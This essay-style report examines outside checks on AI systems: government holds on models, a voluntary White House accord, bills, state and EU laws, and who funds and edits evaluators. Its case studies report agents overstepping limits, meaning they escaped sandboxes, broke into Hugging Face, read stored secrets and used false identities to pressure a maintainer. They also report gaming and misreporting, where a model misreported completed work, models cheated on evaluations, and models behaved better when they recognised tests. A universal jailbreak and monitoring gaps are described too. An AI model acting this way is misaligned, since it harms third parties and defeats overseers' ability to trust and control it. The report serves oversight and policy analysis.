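Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department showed that it could restrict access to a model without the developer's consent. Researchers at Amazon had reportedly bypassed the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and got it to perform cybersecurity tasks it should have refused. The department's export-control bureau told Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and a restricted model, Mythos 5. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

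Anthropic argued that other models on the market could do the same things, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days. In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* objects that the two sides negotiated these terms in private, so the next company can't use them to learn what the government expects.

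Later in June, the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet. Sam Altman wrote to staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during a preview period (Hashim, 2026, *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*). Hashim calls this a de facto licensing system. He is frustrated that it has no defined standards, but would rather the government acted without them than not at all.

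One of these holds took effect within hours, which shows that governments are not always too slow. The holds provide much less evidence that governments are skilled. The centre at NIST tests models but cannot restrict them, while the bureau that restricted Fable 5 does not mainly evaluate models. The Atlantic Council article proposes that the bureau act only on a written finding from the centre, under published criteria, and that emergency orders expire after 30 days unless the government produces new evidence. It also warns that companies may stop sharing information voluntarily if it can be used against them. Compulsory disclosure would largely remove that problem.

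### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. ANI's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its four "layers" of control. Each company sets up internal controls, has an internal team check them, brings in an outsider, and has an independent committee of directors receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

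The third layer is loosely worded. The company will "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether its "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". Because of the words "or evaluator", a company could hire a firm to run some tests and never face an audit against stated criteria. The assessment also measures the controls only against what the company intended them to do, so a monitor designed to catch hacking could pass while an agent lied to customers.

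None of the four layers requires the assessment to come before a launch or to be published. The outsider's findings go to the directors, yet according to the accord, the arrangement will give the public confidence.

The accord says companies "should" take these steps, according to Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, although ANI reports that it "mandates" them. It has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". National Law Review points out that it sets no penalties or detailed test standards and puts no agency in charge of supervising the companies. The accord still marks a change of attitude, because Trump's officials had previously distrusted many outside evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI down.

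The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* defends the voluntary approach. Companies can pick an auditor who understands their technology without waiting for the government to license one, and an audit may reveal a faulty process before anyone gets hurt. The Federal Trade Commission might also be able to punish a company that broke a public promise. The word "should" in the accord would make such a case harder to win, although the accord also says that the companies are "committed to doing this".

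Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society considers strong legal liability and regulation essential to reducing the risks, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

On 3 December the White House and the companies added dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim for a board committee to review compliance by 31 January. The auditors may therefore start work a month before the companies settle the standards for the controls that the auditors are supposed to assess.

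### Bills that would let the government block a model

Three bills in Congress would replace these promises with legal requirements. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

The bills differ over who does the testing. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with supporters in both parties, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. The MONITOR Act would require official approval before each advanced model's release but leave the checking to independent organisations. The FRONTIER Act also relies on independent organisations and sets no binding federal safety standards.

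Testing before internal use is the most important of these differences, because OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face before any release. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, and government evaluators would need the staff and money that the centre at NIST lacks.

### What the law already requires

Few existing laws on either side of the Atlantic require an outsider to examine an AI system before its launch.

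| Law | Whom it covers | Outside check | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large developers of frontier models | None required | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | None required | January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large developers of frontier models | Annual independent audit | Audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Recommended, not compulsory | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
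| EU Machinery Regulation | Makers of machines with certain safety functions based on machine learning | Assessment before sale | 20 January 2027 |
| California's rules for driverless taxis | Companies that carry paying passengers | Permits from two state agencies | In force |

California and New York rely on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California also requires them to state how much outside evaluators helped assess a new model's catastrophic risks, but a developer can lawfully report that none did.

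Illinois goes further with the first state law in America to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law also includes a test of the auditor's independence, whereas the White House accord does not define the "independent" it uses. However, a company could still launch a model between annual audits. A company audited every January could release a model in February and sell it for eleven months before the next audit.

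The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and try to make them misbehave, but lets the developers do this themselves. NPR describes outside evaluation under the Act as a recommendation. The details are in a code of practice that companies may sign to help show that they comply. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already gone through the process, or the company searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. With only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world, the second exception could apply quite often.

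### Shops, robots and driverless taxis

None of the frontier laws would apply to Andon Labs for running its shop or its café, because it rents its models instead of developing them. The White House accord places no obligation, even a moral one, on anyone who hasn't signed it. An AI agent applied for the police permission that the Stockholm café needed for its outdoor tables, but the café needed no such permission to use the agent.

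The EU AI Act also classes AI that selects job applicants or monitors workers' performance as high-risk, which would probably include an agent like Luna if it hired staff in Europe. Even then, the provider could normally assess its own compliance without an outside body.

Europe is stricter about machines. From 20 January 2027, the Machinery Regulation requires an assessment by a notified body, an organisation that a national government has approved for the purpose, when a safety function has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. For example, if a cleaning robot relies on such a safety function to recognise people and stop before it hits them, the maker needs the outside assessment before selling the robot. If a simple pressure sensor stops the robot, and the robot uses machine learning only to choose which shelf to dust, the maker can usually do the assessment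 itself.

This gives makers a good reason to keep safety functions simple, since a pressure sensor is much easier to test than a neural network. But "self-evolving" is ambiguous. A maker could claim that a network no longer evolves if it stops learning before it leaves the factory, although it might misjudge a crawling baby as badly as one that keeps learning. The regulation doesn't apply to Tau's pilot in San Francisco, and the United States has no equivalent approval for household robots.

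A company running driverless taxis in the same city needs several permits. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. To test without a driver, a company must maintain a communication link with the car, carry $5 million in insurance or equivalent cover, and give the emergency services a plan for dealing with the vehicle. After getting the deployment permit, it needs another permit from the Public Utilities Commission, which reviews its passenger safety plan, before it can charge for driverless rides.

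These permits come closest to what supporters of compulsory checks want, because a company cannot lawfully launch without them. But the DMV relies heavily on what the company certifies about its own cars and does not give them a driving test. It can suspend a permit, as it did in October 2023 after a robotaxi from Cruise, then owned by General Motors, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. The DMV said the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety.

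## What the checks have caught and what they have missed

Even a compulsory check can let a dangerous system through, as the Cruise accident shows. Other checks have stopped systems from reaching customers. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI dropped a nearly finished model because of its own test results. The table lists nine cases for which the public record shows what a checker found and what the company did next.

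| Who checked what | What they found | Did the launch change? | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axon's ethics board: a Taser drone for police, 2021–22 | Police forces might not keep to the safeguards | Axon announced a drone for schools instead | Nine members resigned, and Axon paused the project |
| California's DMV: Cruise's driverless taxis, before October 2023 | Nothing that led it to refuse a permit | No | A car dragged a pedestrian, and the DMV suspended the permit |
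| US government centre: ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | Two flaws that could let an intruder control the agent's computer | No, customers apparently already had the product | OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day |
| Anthropic: Claude Mythos Preview, before wide internal use, 2026 | A 24-hour review did not reveal the most worrying behaviour | No | Monitoring of internal use revealed it |
| UK AI Security Institute: GPT-5.5, April 2026 | A general way past the safeguards against hacking | OpenAI changed the safeguards and went ahead | The institute could not verify the final version |
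| OpenAI: models in training and testing, May–July 2026 | Several signs that agents were getting round their restrictions | No launch was involved, and testing continued | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| UK AI Security Institute: seven models in hacking tests, July 2026 | 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet | No launch was involved | The institute stopped the runs and tightened its controls |
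| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Hacking ability at the company's "Critical" level | Yes, OpenAI slowed the release and restricted access | The UK institute reported unsanctioned attacks in simulations |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | More deception than in the previous model | Yes, OpenAI cancelled it | OpenAI planned to train later models from the same base |

Only the last two checks clearly delayed or stopped a release, and in both cases the company was checking its own model. The two delays that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee requested may also count, but the public doesn't know what was wrong with those models. Outsiders have had more success getting products fixed. British and American government testers both found faults that OpenAI's own staff had missed, and OpenAI fixed them and still launched.

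### GPT-5.5 and the missing retest

GPT-5.5's safeguards mattered a great deal because the model was good at hacking. It could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI still planned to sell it to the public, with safeguards that made it refuse dangerous hacking requests from anyone the company had not vetted.

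Before the release, experts at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) took six hours to find a "universal jailbreak", a way past those safeguards that works for many different requests. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had identified for the test, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not properly check the result because the version it received had a configuration problem.

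OpenAI said its own outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every serious jailbreak they had verified. That is weaker evidence than a retest, because a company can block all the jailbreaks it knows about and still be open to new ones, and the institute had just found one in less than a working day. A useful retest would have given the same experts another six hours, or preferably several days, with the version that customers were about to get. In the summer of 2025, the institute and OpenAI had gone through repeated rounds of attack and repair before GPT-5 came out. Such rounds take time, but Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

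Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the Transformer article, accepts that the repaired safeguards may be robust and that OpenAI can ban users who trigger too many alarms, but he objects that the public has only the company's word for it. He also points out that Anthropic chose not to offer Mythos, a model with similar hacking ability, to the public. The institute had tested both models and found both highly capable. Its findings informed the companies' decisions but did not determine them, since the two companies made opposite choices.

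### The model OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI's own tests had more effect on its next two flagship models. On 7 August 2026 the company said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had "critical" hacking ability. It expanded its tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra came out on 3 September with extra restrictions. If the system flags an action as risky, ChatGPT may ask the user to review it, while tasks started by other companies' software stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

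On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In some tests the model had not accurately disclosed what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking with the user (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point. A *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz adds that the model sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

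This is the best evidence for letting developers check their own systems. The testers found that the model tended to misreport completed work, the company gave up a launch that was weeks away, and no customer used the model. An outside evaluator with four business days might well have missed the problem.

However, this was a fairly easy case. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, so OpenAI still had a new flagship to sell. The faults also made the product worse, since few customers want an assistant that lies about what it has done. Sam Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business because the model would not have been good for users. A harder test would be a model that customers like but that endangers other people. Outsiders also can't tell how far the model fell short, because the press accounts don't include its failure rates or the pass mark. Engadget's *OpenAI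 reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI planned to find the cause and use further training to reward the right behaviour.

### Hugging Face: harm before any launch review

OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the hacking of Hugging Face in July 2026, so a pre-launch review, however strict, would never have examined it. The agents were taking a test of hacking ability and hacked Hugging Face to look for the answers.

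The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Agents in training started leaving each other messages, and some got internet access that OpenAI had not allowed | An internal team saw some of this around 26 May |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to a hacking test | On-call staff, who advised that the test need not stop |
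| 4–5 July | Agents overloaded an internal service, and investigators found that an agent had gained administrator control of it | Incident responders, but their leaders did not see the significance of the agents' messages |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests after repairs | Staff running the tests |
| 8 July | Agents got back onto the internet | Apparently nobody at OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detected and stopped the intrusion |
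| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the attack | The public, though not whose agents were responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data was affected | Neither company knew of OpenAI's role |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to connect its agents with the attack | OpenAI, which told Hugging Face on 20 July |
| 21 July | OpenAI published its first statement | The public |

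The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the tool meant to detect intruders, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised its own models were responsible.

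OpenAI had at least three chances to prevent the attack: in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. Its monitoring worked on the last two occasions, but people decided that testing could continue or resume. The team that saw the messages in May had information that the incident response leaders still lacked in July. The failure was therefore as much about judgement and communication as about technology. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

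OpenAI also had a better monitor that it wasn't using. Customers' versions of its models run with an automatic reviewer that looks for dangerous actions. When OpenAI later ran this reviewer on records from the incident, it flagged many of them. The company had left such protections off to measure the models' full hacking ability. That is a reasonable aim, but a monitor that only alerts staff could have run without affecting the score.

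According to OpenAI (2026), its board's safety committee oversaw the company's review after the attack and received regular briefings on the new restrictions. The committee may not have known about the earlier warnings.

### What the outside assessors could examine

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research investigate on its premises for six days (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice because of gaps in the data, according to a passage from the report quoted in a LessWrong discussion. The researchers read about 1,300 records of agents' work, including the models' unedited reasoning, and spoke to staff. METR took no payment.

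They found that about 1,200 agents had used the unapproved message board and 700 had joined the attack. The agents were mostly trying to pass the test, and rarely seemed to be deceiving people for its own sake. They put much of their effort into making stolen answers look legitimate to the automatic scorer.

The agreement with OpenAI excluded the questions that matter most for judging the company. According to Greenblatt (2026), these included how well the safeguards worked, how far the intrusion went, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and repairs were adequate. Nearly all the records came from 7–13 July, which left out the warnings in May and June. The assessors did not see OpenAI's technical report before it came out and did not check its claims. The public account of the warnings OpenAI missed therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI. The account is unflattering, which makes it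 more believable, but an outsider might have asked why the on-call staff let the test continue and whether anyone had objected.

### Moving the check to an earlier stage

In August OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and announced stricter rules, although it said these were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face. Automated monitors must now alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the run (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). This rule would have required staff to stop the test on 27 June, because they had traced the alert to real activity by the agents. The new measures add an average of 20 per cent to the computing needed for parts of training, so the company has an ongoing reason to relax them.

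OpenAI also introduced an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*. A check at that stage might have helped in July. But Anthropic's experience suggests that such a test can easily be too short. Anthropic reviewed Claude Mythos Preview for 24 hours before letting its staff use the model widely as an agent. The most concerning behaviour appeared only later, while staff were using the model under monitoring. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that a short review could hardly reproduce the long tasks on networked computers that had worried the company. It concludes that developers should rely less on testing beforehand and more on gradual deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation.

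The new rules did not stop agents from escaping. In September, an OpenAI agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. The harm was trivial this time, and the company again paused training of its most capable models.

### When the testers cause the incident

Outside checkers have had similar accidents. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which the institute gave seven models hacking challenges. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer refused the code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people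 being alert.

The actions began on 25 July. On 28 July the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems, and it stopped every run within about an hour. According to OpenAI's account of outside hacking tests, the institute told the company on 3 August that one of its models was involved. The institute also notified GitHub, which hosted the project, and arranged to discuss an independent review with METR.

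The institute had deliberately left the internet connection open and switched off the developers' filters to find out what the models could do at their best. It had judged this safe for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. General office security monitoring caught the agents, and nobody had built a monitor for the tests themselves. Some tasks contained errors that made them look impossible to complete legitimately, but agents also misbehaved in some runs where the task was sound.

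Seventeen of the 19 actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. It was responsible for nine of the ten runs, or about 21 per cent of the 43 in which it took part. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for one run, or about 3 per cent of its 35. These percentages are not reliable estimates of the models' normal rates of misbehaviour, because the runs influenced one another. One agent had left messages and accounts that later agents found and used. The 3/n rule from the section on driverless trucks doesn't apply here because it assumes independent runs.

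Anthropic found four incidents of its own, all in hacking tests that a single outside partner had built, according to its *Alignment assessment of cybersecurity incidents*. The testers told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty setting had left it connected. Anthropic then searched its records for other cases, had Claude review the 9.2 million records that an initial scan had flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

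A hacking test with a live internet connection is itself an experimental deployment, and this one put people at risk without their consent. It makes sense to ask a tester, as one would a developer, who approved the test, who was watching, and who could stop it. The institute's answers in July were poor. But it discovered the problem itself, published a detailed account, and has since said that internet access is no longer allowed by default and staff must justify it each time.

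### Why a test result may not carry over to use

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is "very difficult" to learn much about untested settings from test results. Three things can change between the test and the product.

A model's behaviour depends on its instructions, its filters and the software around it. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI measured how often its models tried to break into the systems around them during the hacking test. The tendency could drop more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. A test without these protections can therefore greatly exaggerate the danger to customers, while a good result for the protected product is weak evidence about the unprotected version that the company's researchers are using. A third problem arose with GPT-5.5, whose final configuration differed from the tested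 one. Nobody outside the company can say whether the change helped.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* states that in tests GPT-5.6 Sol could not carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target by itself. In July it took part in one that succeeded. The statement may still be true, because Sol accounted for only about 5 per cent of the activity and could use what stronger agents had discovered. But testing one model alone could not show what it would do as one of 700 agents. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that results become less dependable as testers move from a single model to a whole system and then to several agents working together.

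Two tests of GPT-6 Astra illustrate how much results depend on the setting. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in a simulation of 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 serious warnings for misconduct and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. That is about one in 1,600 tasks for Astra and one in 740 for Sol, so the newer model looks safer. The UK institute, AISI, built a different simulation, about attacks on software that other programs depend on. It reported on 28 September, more than three weeks after the release, that Astra made unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both findings can be right, but a buyer who saw only one would misjudge how Astra behaves in the other kind of work.

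A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has written that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where they believe nobody is watching. In April the UK institute put an agent in a closed test environment and tried to hide its location from it. The agent still identified the institute and one of its operators.

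Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of real tasks, but recognises nine out of ten tests and behaves perfectly in those. Only 100 of 1,000 tests would then be informative, and the model would have about a 37 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of passing them all. If it did, a tester applying the 3/n rule to 1,000 clean results would conclude that the failure rate is below 0.3 per cent, less than a third of the true rate. Making the tests harder to recognise would help much more than adding tests of the same kind.

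A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. In Anthropic's four incidents, the model had been told that the real internet was a simulation. The UK institute could not be certain when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people. If developers train models to expect tests everywhere, a model may do real damage because it believes nothing is at stake.

Scores can also be wrong because models cheat. The institute found in July that models had cheated in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. If a model finds the answer instead of solving the problem, its score overstates its skill. Testers can't detect this from the score alone, so they have to read the record of how the model reached its answer.

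Testing is still useful, and some of its results are reassuring. Mallen thinks there is now fairly strong evidence, from tests and from reading what the models did, that current models do not game their tasks for the sake of some long-term goal.

### New York City's experience with compulsory audits

A check can also fail because companies don't carry it out. The best evidence of this comes from hiring software. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required yearly independent bias audits of certain automated tools that employers use to choose among applicants or employees. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool.

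The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and ethnic group by dividing the group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.42 ÷ 0.50 = 0.84. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low one and keep using the tool.

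For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster, Briana Vecchione and colleagues sent 155 student investigators to look for audit reports and notices to applicants from 391 employers, as a job applicant would. They found audit reports from 18 employers, or about 5 per cent, and notices from 13. The 373 employers without audit reports did not necessarily break the law, which covers only tools that largely replace or heavily influence a human decision and lets each employer judge whether its own tool does so. An outsider cannot tell whether an employer without a published audit uses no such tool, has decided that the law doesn't apply, or is ignoring it. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

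Nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8. Hiring software may be fairer than its critics fear, but an employer with a bad result also has a strong incentive to decide that the law doesn't cover its tool, so the published audits probably make hiring software look fairer than it is.

The New York State Comptroller later reviewed how well the city was enforcing the law, in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025). State auditors found at least 17 potential cases of non-compliance among 32 companies where the city's consumer and worker protection department had found only one. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Complaints are a poor measure of compliance because applicants seldom know that software rejected them. Some complaints also might not have reached the department, since the city's 311 line misdirected three-quarters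 of the auditors' test calls.

Both studies measured whether employers followed the law, and neither shows whether the audits made hiring fairer. They are still a warning for AI audit laws such as the one in Illinois. Frontier developers will find it harder to claim that such a law doesn't apply to them, because they are few and well known. But the makers of shop agents and household robots could become as numerous as New York's employers, and a regulator that waits for complaints would probably miss most of those that skipped the audit.

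### Why nobody knows how much harm the checks prevent

Nobody has compared AI deployments that had a safety board or pre-launch audit with similar deployments that didn't, the way a medical trial compares patients who get a medicine with patients who don't. Project Vend recorded its failures in unusual detail, but it had no second shop without human reviewers. Because OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, nobody can find out what harm the model would have done.

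Comparing accident rates at companies that already use checks with rates at companies that don't would be misleading, because cautious companies choose more checks and their caution also prevents accidents in other ways. Suppose cautious companies have one accident a year each, careless ones have four, and only the cautious ones hire auditors. The audited companies would have 75 per cent fewer accidents per company even if the auditors did nothing.

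Other biases make the checks look less effective than they are. Developers and governments most heavily test the most capable models, which can also do the most damage, so the most thoroughly tested models may have the longest list of incidents. Companies that search for incidents also find more of them. Anthropic searched millions of records and reported its four cases, whereas a company that never searched could truthfully report none. Successes are harder to see than failures because the advice of boards and committees usually stays private.

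An insurer could run a trial on small deployments by choosing at random which customers have to pass an outside test before launch. If 2 per cent of untested agents cause a large loss each year and testing halves that, the insurer would need about 2,300 customers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. A trial like this wouldn't work for frontier developers because there are far too few of them.

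A more practical way to study frontier audits is to plant known faults and count how many the auditors find. The UK institute has run this type of exercise, using an "auditing game" to compare ten methods of detecting models that deliberately do badly on tests. If auditors found 40 of 50 planted faults, readers would have some idea of how far to trust a clean report from them. The planted faults would have to be realistic, and the results would not show whether a company would act on a real one.

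## Who chooses, pays and edits the checkers

A competent auditor may still leave faults out of a report if a harsh one would lose them the next contract. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. Enron collapsed, and thousands of people lost jobs and pensions.

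AI evaluators have far fewer possible clients than accounting firms do, because only a handful of companies develop frontier models. They also need access that those companies control. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that an auditor with an unfavourable report has to wonder, "Is my business going to dry up?" Even an evaluator who takes no money may have to please the developer to be invited back.

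### Anthropic's choice of Accenture

On 18 September 2026, six days after Dario Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as the first of them. Faculty, an AI company that Accenture bought in 2026, leads the work, which includes red-teaming Anthropic's models. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

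The previous December, Anthropic (2025) had already announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 of the firm's staff on Claude. Accenture earns money by helping clients use Claude, so a finding that Claude was unsafe could hurt its own sales. Arthur Andersen had a similar conflict when it audited Enron while also selling it consulting. After Enron collapsed, the United States barred accounting firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

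Anthropic said it would pay Accenture directly because of the "importance and urgency of this work", but that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. The urgency argument is reasonable, since no such pool exists yet. A large consulting firm can also supply more people than METR, which has fewer than 50 full-time staff. But according to Clubic, Anthropic wants evaluators who own no shares in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may pass that test because it could survive without Anthropic's business, although it would still have a lot to lose if that business ended.

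On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including the Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They set three minimum conditions for an evaluating organisation:

- Frontier AI companies do not own or govern it.
- It has no other significant commercial business with them.
- It accepts no payment or other reward that depends on its findings.

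Accenture fails the second condition. Reuters reports that the letter had more than 200 signatures by October and describes it as the evaluators' own list of conditions. The evaluators therefore had something to gain, because a ban on commercial ties would exclude a large competitor. That is a reason to examine the condition carefully, but accountants work under a similar one.

OpenAI chose its four assessors too. According to a report in The Information, relayed by thezvi, one of them, Goodfire, had turned down an offer from OpenAI to discuss a purchase worth over $5 billion, or OpenAI had at least considered making such an offer. A refusal would suggest that Goodfire values its independence, but an assessor that its client might one day buy has an unusual reason to stay on good terms with that client.

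Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of an assessor's team. The magazine is not a neutral observer, because its parent organisation is suing OpenAI. OpenAI has good security reasons to vet anyone who will handle unreleased models, but vetting would also let it keep out a particular critic. It could reduce suspicion that it is doing so by giving the assessor a written reason for each rejection and letting the assessor publish the number of people rejected.

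### Donations or fees

METR and Apollo Research have opposite policies on money. METR is funded mainly by donations. It has never accepted funding from AI companies, even for investigating the attack on Hugging Face, and it refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers. CNBC reports that METR raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. With that much money, METR could lose a developer's goodwill without getting into financial trouble.

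METR does accept extensive free use of the companies' models, which it needs for its research. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and other critics also question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Refusing a company's money does not remove friendships or shared beliefs. Donors who give because they fear AI might also prefer alarming results, though METR's findings don't simply follow that preference. In its Frontier Risk Report, METR concluded that agents inside AI companies in early 2026 could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not make them hard to shut down.

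The UK's AI Security Institute, one of METR's donors, arranged to discuss an independent review with METR after the institute's own agents misbehaved in July. If METR carries out that review, it will be examining one of its funders. METR has a policy of disclosing conflicts it can't remove, and this would be a good case for using it.

Apollo Research generally charges developers the market rate. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators need fair pay if the field is to grow into an established industry. Apollo refuses any fee that depends on the outcome, and any separate grants or investments from organisations it expects to evaluate. Staff don't take part in evaluating companies in which they have a financial interest.

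These rules would satisfy the letter's condition on payment. They prevent a developer from offering a bonus for favorable findings, but Apollo may still hope for another contract. METR's policy removes that motive, but it would be hard for the whole field to adopt. Koivula and Tlaie call philanthropic money too unpredictable and too scarce to support enough assessors, and few donors would pay to check every delivery robot. Fees already fund the certification of ordinary AI agents, and AIUC both sells the certificates and performs the tests behind them.

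### What an unpaid evaluator left out

METR has been unusually open about how its need for access affects its work. The four companies in the *Frontier Risk Report* had no right to approve the published text. But METR let any company withdraw silently before it approved METR's use of its confidential information, so readers can't know whether a fifth company started the process, disliked what METR was finding and left.

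METR also admits that it challenged redactions only when it had a fairly strong case, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, which a buyer or a legislator might want. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It explains these choices partly by its need for good working relationships with the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing suggests that it hid a serious danger.

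The same pressure affected METR and Redwood Research's report on Hugging Face. OpenAI redacted confidential information, and the researchers changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to its comments. According to Reuters, they said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. They also acknowledged that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents influenced their drafting and redaction decisions.

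Evaluators who believe that outside investigations reduce danger have an honest reason to soften their reports, even if the developer never threatens them, because a harsh report might lead the developer to refuse further investigations. The law could remove that reason by requiring developers to admit investigators after a serious incident.

### Who edits the reports

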